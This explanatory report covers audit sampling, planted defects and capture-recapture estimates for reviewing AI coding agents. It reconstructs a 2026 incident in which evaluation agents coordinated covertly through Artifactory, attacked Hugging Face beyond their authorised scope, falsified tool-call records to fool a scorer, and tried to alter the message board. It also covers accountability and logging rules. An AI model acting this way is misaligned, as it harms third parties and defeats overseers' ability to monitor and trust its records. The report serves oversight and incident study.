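
Selecting changes after release means that some bad ones will already have reached customers. When people need to read changes before release, the pipeline can hold every finished change for a short time and then draw the sample. The coding agent will have completed its work by then, so it can't treat the selected changes differently.

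### Planted defects

The sample-size formula requires a detection rate, and real problems may be too rare to estimate one. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed problems are enough to measure a detection rate of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contain a problem, people have to screen about 1,000 to find 100. At the shop's rate of 0.5%, they would have to screen 20,000, twice as many changes as the pipeline produces in a year.

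A company can instead plant defects. Someone outside the review team adds faulty changes to the reading queue, keeps a sealed list of them, and counts how many the readers find. If they find 30 of 50, the measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 46% to 72%. A cautious company would use the lower end, which raises the number of clean changes needed to rule out a 1% rate from 498 to about 650. The pipeline must also reliably remove the planted changes before release, or the test could put defects into the released software.

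Realistic defects are hard to make. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct solution to a task to try to create transcripts in which an agent used a leaked answer. The agents often did the task honestly anyway, and some failed it, so the transcripts contained little or nothing for a reader to find. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the reader models almost always noticed, but real agents are unlikely to be so open. The researchers used these transcripts only to develop their readers and left them out of the accuracy figures.

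If planted defects are easier to find than real ones, the measured detection rate will be too high. Suppose readers find 60% of the planted defects but only 30% of real ones. A clean sample of 498 then rules out only problem rates above 2%, rather than above 1%. One remedy is to reuse faults that once got past review, such as the deleted retry limit, after changing the names and details so readers don't recognise them. Another is to record results separately for each kind of fault, because readers might find nearly every deleted limit but miss most of the limits an agent has raised to a million.

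### Estimating what both readers missed

Comparing the problems found by two readers who examine the same records separately can show roughly how many problems both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If people confirm 30 of the problems that the first reader reports and 24 of those that the second reports, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The readers found 36 different problems between them, so about 4 are left.

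The first reader found 18 of the second reader's 24 problems, or 75%. If it found 75% of all problems, then its 30 are 75% of 40. In general,

estimated total = (first reader's problems × second reader's problems) ÷ problems in common = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different problems, so an estimated four remain. The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold, and with these numbers the total could easily be as high as 45.

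The main assumption is that each reader is as likely to find a problem the other found as one the other missed. If some problems are hard for both, the estimate is too low. Suppose another 20 bad changes break rules that neither reader was given. Both readers miss all 20, so the formula still gives 40 when the true total is 60.

In the results of Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 70 of every 100 real cases of access to the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42. Together they found 75, so both found 37 of the same cases. The formula gives 70 × 42 ÷ 37, or about 79 cases in total, which would leave about four unfound, but according to the human labels the models missed 25.

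The calculation can also overestimate the total. For unclear formats, the two models tended to find different cases, so it gives about 125 cases for every 100 real ones, although that figure rests on only 20 confirmed cases. Readers that work in different ways, such as a model and a person, are less likely to miss the same cases than two similar models. A company can also plant a known number of defects and run the calculation on them to see how far off the estimate tends to be for its own pair of readers.

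### Whether sampling can catch a single disaster

Critics of sampling correctly point out that a sample will probably miss a single bad change that could ruin a company. A random sample of 299 out of 10,000 changes has a 3% chance of including any particular one. If the reviewer notices 60% of the problems in the changes they read, the chance of catching a particular bad change is less than 2%.

If even one error of a certain kind would be unacceptable, the company needs to check every change for it. An ordinary program can reject any merge that removes a required limit. A person can read every change that affects payments or permissions, which in the example means 500 changes a year instead of 10,000. A reader model can read the rest, and if its detection rate is 80%, it has an 80% chance of flagging the one change that contains such an error. The company can use sampling and planted defects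 to check whether the rate really is 80%.

Sampling can also reveal a common fault before it causes serious damage. Most of the rules that an agent drops may do no harm, because their absence matters only during an outage or when an unusual order arrives. If the pipeline drops a required rule in 1% of its changes, a random sample of 299 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one such change, whether or not it has caused any damage. The company can then fix the way it shortens contexts before the agent drops a rule whose loss would do more harm, such as a retry limit.

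Some disasters will have no harmless precursors and will break no written rule. A reader asked a general question such as "Is anything here unusual?" might notice one, but a broad question usually brings more false alarms. If the damage would be irreversible, the reading also has to happen before release, since even a perfect reader can't undo a payment or a disclosure.

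## How investigators reconstructed the agent incidents of 2026

The fullest public test of these methods followed an attack by AI agents in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack largely from records that nobody had read while the agents were running. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

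OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents did so. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its internal systems.

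The agents in these evaluation runs weren't building anything for release, so there was no merge or approval to examine, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers' agents run with. The investigators also had the agents' raw reasoning, which most companies that use hosted models can't get. The work of reading the archive does carry over to a product pipeline. The transcripts were very long and had gaps, the agents influenced one another through a channel nobody had set up for that, and there was far too much for people to read.

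### Choosing what to read

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July. The copy held about 20 million files and directories, most of them unrelated to the agents' conversations. The agents started their messages with "zz", apparently because the tool they used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Filtering for that prefix left 1.2 million entries.

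Most of those entries were pieces of files, because each entry could hold only a short text. A program grouped the pieces by name and number, put them in order and tried to decode the result. It identified 5,855 files, averaging 179 pieces each, and decoded 4,489 of them. Counting each file once reduced the 1.2 million entries to just over 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities that the agents had used. This kind of search can miss agents that did things the searcher doesn't already know about. To see how much it had missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those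 to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%, which meant that the investigators had been describing the attack without seeing most of it.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the board followed by "zz". The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

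The second search was simpler, and it worked better because it didn't depend on assumptions about what an attack looks like. Its larger set of results also showed that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in messages, was a name, usually that of one agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had previously assumed it referred to a stage of a joint project.

A company investigating the duplicate charges could make the same mistake by collecting only the transcripts that mention retries, because the agent that approved the change may never have used the word.

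### Estimating what was missing

Wijk and colleagues repeated the tracing test on the larger set with a new random sample of 100 messages. This time they found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases. In six more, they found an agent that had probably written the message or the script that sent it, but not the action itself. They couldn't identify the sender of the remaining message.

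The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Both figures are uncertain because the sample was only 100. By the Wilson formula, 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 95% to almost 100%, and 93 out of 100 with a share from about 86% to 97%.

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early. Others had gaps because OpenAI's systems sometimes reset the isolated environment in which an agent ran, erasing the latest part of its transcript and memory. The messages it had posted stayed on the board, and one agent found messages of its own there that it didn't remember sending.

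The investigators could estimate the gaps in the transcript only because the board had survived separately, which is a good reason to keep two records of the same events in different places. They also tried to estimate the loss from the resets themselves. Their calculation gave 7.5% of the agents' activity after they encountered the board, but the investigators lowered the figure to 3–4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so outsiders can't check the correction.

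The tracing test covers only what agents posted on the main board. Some agents also exchanged messages elsewhere in Artifactory or shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators found nothing that contradicts this estimate, but they didn't examine it closely.

### Rebuilding the times

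Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the actions in between had no timestamps. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The order of entries within a transcript usually shows which action came first, but investigators needed to know when each action happened to compare one agent's actions with another's.

They used moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example because it asked its computer for the date or received a dated reply from a website. Between two such moments, they assumed that every step took equally long. If the known times are t₁ and t₂ and there are n steps from one to the other, step k gets the time

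t = t₁ + (k ÷ n)(t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an agent sees the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, 40 steps later. The method puts the tenth step at 10:05. But if the third step was a 15-minute wait, the tenth happened at about 10:16.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur in clusters, so a hidden one usually has close neighbours.

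To check their estimated times, the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The estimates were correct to within seconds for the ten actions at which the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such actions. Twenty actions are enough to show that the method generally works, but too few to reveal rare large errors. Some estimates near the start or end of a transcript may still be hours off.

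Such errors matter when someone wants to know which agent had an idea first. The investigators date the first widely discussed falsification of a tool result to the afternoon of 9 July. Three other agents seem to have falsified results earlier that day, but the investigators can't rule out errors in those times. All this work would have been unnecessary if the system had stored a time with each action.

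### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If each held only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which they say greatly helped them analyse the data efficiently.

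The investigators asked the model twelve questions about every part of every transcript, such as whether an agent had attacked Hugging Face or tried to deceive a person. They had the model explain what was happening in each entry it flagged and rate the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model then examined the flagged entries and wrote reports, and the investigators checked selected passages by hand.

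The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and some were wrong. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A subtler problem was that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analysis agent, running on the same model, to review the case. It cited other agents' approval of the change on the message board and suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

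GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have.

The scans also missed relevant transcripts. An early scan for deception didn't detect the falsified tool records. A later scan for tampering found 96 transcripts that contained them but missed several others, including that of the agent that had started the message board. These misses make the negative findings less certain. For example, another scan looked for agents that had considered warning a person about the attack. It returned ten hits, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents gave a warning. The investigators don't report what share of such cases the scan detected, so more agents may have considered one.

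They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. They also say a similar investigation without AI would have been infeasible in the time they had.

### Falsified entries, a locked model and a limited scope

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the command or result recorded for at least one tool call. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. Tamper-evident storage would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system saved them.

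All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The researchers can't rule out more careful falsifications, which would be designed to be harder to detect. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, which helped the researchers, and a separate scan found no sign that any agent had tried to disguise that reasoning.

OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding. The company reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

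Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, they had administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. Hourly hashes of the board, stored with an outside party, would have shown whether anyone changed the earlier messages.

The investigators also couldn't replay any decisions made by the main model, an internal OpenAI research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers, so nobody outside the company could test whether an agent with a solvable task would have joined the attack.

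According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. That is strong evidence of a link between impossible tasks and the misbehaviour, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep working.

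OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

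METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this concern, which no redaction policy would reveal, influenced some of their choices in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI and Hugging Face each produced their own reconstruction. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day as the 91-page independent one. The two can be compared event by event (all times are UTC).

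| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the main board, 8 July | 23:00 | 16:01 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40; two credentials | 09:41; 14 credentials |
| A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

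The last three times match closely. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both reports describe the same runs, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines.

The seven-hour gap in the first row is probably there because the two reports used different definitions. The agent that started the board wrote its messages as directory names. According to the investigators, it discovered that it could create directories about seven hours before it used one to ask other agents for help. OpenAI seems to have used the time of the first directory, and the investigators the time of the first message. Neither report explains why one gives two credentials and the other 14.

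Hugging Face's reconstruction is more independent, since the company began it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later, more detailed account. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It got them from logs that the attackers had left on an outside code sandbox they were using, not simply from its own servers' logs.

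The two sides agree on how the attack developed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals from Hugging Face's data, and 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, fall on 11 July. Traffic on the message board peaked the same day.

In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face refers throughout to "the agent", but the transcripts show about 700 agents. Some specialised in one part of the attack, while others assigned the work. Investigators would find it hard to tell one busy attacker from hundreds that shared tools and credentials if the logs showed only actions.

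The accounts also differ on the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Their evidence is the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%.

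The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same trace on a server whether it is looking for answers or for clues about the scoring. The two could be told apart only by reading the agent's reasoning, and the people who had access to it still described the motive differently.

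It was much clearer that the attack was unauthorised. The instructions limited the agents to one specified vulnerability, and one agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The investigators found many agents that recognised the attack was out of scope, but only one that refused to take part for that reason.

### How long the evidence went unread

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not who had done it. OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible but didn't know that they had attacked anyone. OpenAI says the two companies connected their findings on 20 July. While investigating a different alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026),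 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

The attack was one of several events that OpenAI or its investigators recognised late, although the evidence was in storage.

| What the agents did | When | When someone recognised it | What prompted this | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the first message for other agents in Artifactory | 12 May | About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board | Artifactory and training transcripts |
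| Gained administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | Artifactory stopped working under the load | Unauthorised accounts and plug-ins in Artifactory |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alert about other activity, then the matching credentials | Transcripts, the message board and files on an outside service |
| Falsified tool records | From 9 July | 15–16 August | The investigators followed up an earlier scan for deception | Transcripts |

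OpenAI traced the break-ins in the second and third rows because people noticed an overloaded server and an unusual pattern of account activity. Transcripts in which agents openly discussed what they were doing had not drawn attention.

Reading the evidence earlier might not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. When OpenAI dealt with the administrator break-in a week later, its incident response leaders still didn't realise what the message board meant, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack grew out of those runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as an account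 of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of models that read agents' reasoning as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and its report gives no false alarm rate. If the system raised hundreds of false alarms a day, staff might have missed the real one.

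Other incidents in 2026 also took months to emerge. Agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June. Their developer learned of it in August and reported it to the government in September. Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations began in April, and the company disclosed them in July. Google confirmed in September that a breach had occurred during its evaluations in May. The July and September dates for Anthropic and Google are when the public found out, so they don't show how long the evidence went unread or how long the companies spent investigating it.

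## Who answers for a decision that nobody read

Suppose the investigation of the duplicate charges succeeds. The stored context shows that the line about three retries was gone when the agent wrote its change, reruns suggest its absence mattered, and the archive records which review agent approved the merge. Someone still has to answer for the charges. That can mean repaying the customers, repairing the pipeline, or facing a manager or a court, and one person rarely does all three.

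### Matching responsibility to control

Jarmak argues that people should be responsible for an outcome only as far as they had the ability and authority to control it. To apply this, a company lists what each role can authorise, alter, stop or reverse. It then checks, using the ordinary account of the person in that role and not an administrator's, whether that person has the authority, information, tools and time to do those things. An engineer who may cancel a deployment but can't see the evidence that it is faulty doesn't really control it.

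The table applies this to the retry change.

| Candidate | What they controlled | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the specification | The wording of the retry limit | Added a test that fails if the limit disappears |
| Engineer who requested the task | The request to make payments survive outages | Repeated the limit in the request |
| Owner of the release gate | The merge policy | Required a person or a fixed check for payment code |
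| Whoever granted the agent's permissions | The agent's access to payment code | Withheld access, or made it depend on a stricter gate |
| The firm | Staffing, budget and all the roles above | Any of the above |
| Model provider | The model and, in some set-ups, the shortening of its context | Trained a more careful model, or shown customers what it removed |

The specification's author bears little responsibility because the specification stated the limit correctly. Respondents to the LeadDev survey most often named the person who requested the change, but here that person controlled only one sentence at the start of the run. The owner of the release gate had much more control, since every change passed through the gate and a simple check for the retry limit would have stopped this one whether or not the agent had seen the rule. The agent needed access to payment code to do the job, so granting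 it was a mistake only if nobody made sure that the gate covered such code.

The model provider's responsibility depends on what the reconstruction finds. If the limit was in the context and the model didn't follow it, the model failed, but the provider knew nothing about this shop's rules and couldn't have stopped the merge. If the provider's own servers removed the limit from the context, the provider bears more responsibility, because it controlled a step that the shop couldn't inspect. The shop's engineers could still have added a check before the merge.

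Customers deal only with the firm, so the firm should repay them regardless of what happened inside it. But holding the firm responsible doesn't settle who has to fix the merge policy. Jarmak warns against spreading responsibility so widely that nobody is responsible for a step they could stop. When someone is responsible for a step they can't control, she sees two remedies, which are to give that person the missing controls or to move the responsibility to whoever has them.

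She also separates who wrote a change from who answers for it. When she adopts an outside contributor's code, the record names the contributor as the author and her as the person who decided to merge it. The record of an agent's change can likewise name the agent that wrote it and the person who accepted it.

This only works if the log records whether an agent or a person took each action. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address the problem in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with over 100 contributors, which now has a companion report on agents. Its principle of traceable identity is that people should be able to tell which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. If an agent uses the engineer's login, the log shows the engineer deleting the retry counter. The companion report describes an alternative in which the agent proves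 both its identity and the authority it received. Companies also need a rule for agents that keep working after the person who authorised them has logged off or left.

The evidence for matching responsibility to control is thin, as Jarmak acknowledges. She draws on a conceptual framework and interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, some of whom expected the car to behave differently than it did. The principle is a fair way to assign responsibility, but nobody has shown that companies that follow it have fewer failures.

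### The person nearest the failure

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

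One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

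The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she argues that blaming only them leaves out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

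Seemann expects software to go the same way. He imagines a defendant telling a judge that a language model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the defendant signed off on the release. He says courts may assign responsibility without much regard to how people now make software, though he doesn't claim that this would be fair. He compares the situation to Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, which left the person behind the wheel responsible for the car.

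For the payment service, the person most likely to be blamed is an on-call engineer who clicked "Approve" on the retry change at the end of a queue of 60. Whether the engineer deserves blame depends on what the approval step allowed them to do.

### What a signature certifies

A signature proves who approved a change and when, but not that the person read it, understood it, or could have stopped it. Jarmak calls a control "compliance theater" when it satisfies the written policy without reducing the risk it was meant to address. To test whether an approval step is real, she takes four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues, which can be put as four questions about the retry change.

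| Condition | Question about the approver |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Does clicking "Reject" stop the merge on every route? |
| Access to evidence | Can the approver see the deleted counter and the rule it breaks before deciding? |
| Self-control | Does the approver have time to decide, or does the change merge by default? |
| Fitting intentions | Does the approver know that checking payment rules is part of the job? |

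Jarmak recommends testing these conditions in an isolated copy of the system by rejecting a change, letting a request time out, and removing a program that the gate depends on, then checking what still runs. Her own approval queue failed such an audit because scripts could bypass it when components were missing. Another of her gates stopped blocking changes whenever one required program wasn't installed. She doesn't know how common such faults are.

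An approver who fails the first three conditions through no fault of their own is in a crumple zone. But it is fair to hold the Sentry engineer who barely looked at a change responsible for approving it, because the diff was on the screen and nothing prevented a closer look.

Even well-designed steps may not lead to careful review. Jarmak cites a study by Green, who compared 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what those policies expect of them. Human oversight may work better in code review, because a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the merge.

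Unread approvals also distort other decisions. Jarmak describes a proposal to give an agent more freedom with one type of action once people approve about 95% of its suggestions without changes. If reviewers click "Approve" without reading, the agent reaches 95% no matter how good its work is.

A company can at least make each signature state accurately what the signer did. US rules for electronic records in drug manufacturing require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. A software pipeline could do the same. One engineer might sign "I read this change and compared it with the specification", and another "I did not read this change, but the required checks passed and I accept the release". The second statement is weaker, but it is true and directs an investigator to the checks and whoever chose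 them.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives of companies listed in the United States already certify their financial reports and take responsibility for the internal controls behind them, though they don't read every transaction. Auditors then test those controls. For changes to financial software, they typically check a sample for evidence of testing and of approval by someone other than the developer. This makes missing approvals easy to find, but the record of an approval doesn't show whether the approver read the change.

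### Duties to keep records

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the systems operate (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19, same site). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives a matching duty for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

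These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both dates for deployers.

Six months is a minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which may mean keeping logs longer, though data-protection law may require a shorter period. A company that kept logs for exactly six months could delete the evidence about the confidential CSV exports in the opening example just as someone discovered the fault.

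Article 12 also does not specify most of what a log must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified each result. For other systems, a log could meet a narrow reading of the article and still omit the approver's name, the exact context and the options the agent rejected.

An ordinary coding pipeline probably doesn't fall under these rules. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Neither software development nor taking payments is among them. A pipeline could still fall under the Act in at least three ways.

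Annex III covers AI that allocates work according to individual behaviour or evaluates workers' performance. A pipeline that tracked how well each engineer reviewed code and assigned tasks accordingly could qualify, though one that only writes code doesn't.

The pipeline might also build a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The logging duty would then apply to the finished program, not to the agents that wrote it. But the provider would have to prepare technical documentation that explains the key design choices and the reasons for them, and keep it for ten years. A company would struggle to write this documentation if its agents made those choices without recording any reasons.

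An organisation that puts a general tool to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties even if it developed nothing itself, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

Safety components of critical infrastructure are a harder case. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI fire-alarm controller in a data centre as high-risk, but not AI that handles trouble tickets or optimises a network. The page's examples, none of which is a coding tool, accompany the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the draft isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

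Where the Act does apply, deployers must, besides storing logs, monitor the system's operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says the evidence for this is a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, and warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove it. However, neither article of the Act sets a schedule for reading the logs, and a company might monitor its system mainly through dashboards and complaints.

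### Duties to review them

Drug manufacturers face a stricter duty. US regulations require a factory's quality unit to review the production records of each batch before the batch is released. In 2018 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this to audit trails, the automatic records of who created, changed or deleted data. If a regulation says when someone must review the data, the same person should review the audit trail at that time. Otherwise the company decides how often to review it, based on risk. The FDA compares the task to checking the crossed-out entries on a paper form. A reviewer may find, for example, that a laboratory repeated a failed purity test until it passed and reported only the last result.

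The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published similar guidance in the same year. It doesn't require reviewers to read every login and keystroke, and the company uses a risk assessment to decide which audit trails need routine review. The guidance also lets companies use exception reports to narrow down what people read. A search tool that the company has validated, meaning shown to work, picks out types of abnormal data or actions that the company defined beforehand, and a person then investigates what the tool finds.

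PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, relies more on automation. Card companies enforce it through contracts, and it applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. These organisations must review security events and the logs of critical systems at least once a day. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to use automated tools for these reviews, because there are too many entries for people to read, and they must follow up the anomalies that the tools find. They must keep the logs for a year, with the latest three months immediately available.

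Daily log review probably wouldn't have revealed the deleted retry limit. The tools detect signs of intrusion, and an authorised agent editing a file through the normal route doesn't look like an intruder. PCI DSS separately requires manual or automated code review of custom software before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and know secure coding practices, and management must approve the change. The rule targets security vulnerabilities, so a missing retry limit could pass either kind of review.

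| Rule | What the company must keep | What it must review | How far a program may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The system's operation, with no set schedule for reading logs | Not specified in the logging rules |
| US drug manufacturing rules and FDA guidance | Production records and their audit trails | Both, before the batch is released | A person remains responsible for the review |
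| MHRA guidance | Audit trails for relevant data | Those that a risk assessment selects | A validated tool may select exceptions for a person |
| PCI DSS, logs | Logs for a year | Security events and critical systems, daily | Required, with follow-up of anomalies |
| PCI DSS, custom code | Evidence of review and change approval | Code, before release | Permitted |

A duty to keep records helps only after someone has a reason to look at them. The transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face existed while the attack was under way, but OpenAI didn't connect them with it until a week later. A duty to review records can prevent harm. Review is practical in a drug factory partly because a batch record has a known format and an expected result for each step. A coding agent's transcript has neither, and may run to millions of tokens.

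The MHRA's approach seems the easiest to transfer. A company could define exceptions in advance, such as a deleted limit, a changed permission or an approval by an agent without authority over the code, and have a person review every one before release. A reader model could search for the exceptions that need judgement. The company would then validate the model by measuring its detection rate on the company's own records, and would include that rate in the signed release record.

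### What an auditor would see

Bengio and colleagues include auditability among their ten principles for agents, meaning that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the work and afterwards. The companion report divides the job of reconstructing and verifying them.

- Agent developers build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.
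- Deployers adapt the logs to their own use, protect them from alteration and set up alerts.
- When several companies' agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them keeps the trail consistent.

An auditor of the retry change would therefore expect the request, every file the agent opened, the exact edit, the test result and the approval. Most of these are routine to record. The agent's reasoning may be available only in encrypted form, and testing whether the specification influenced the choice would require a replay as well as a log.

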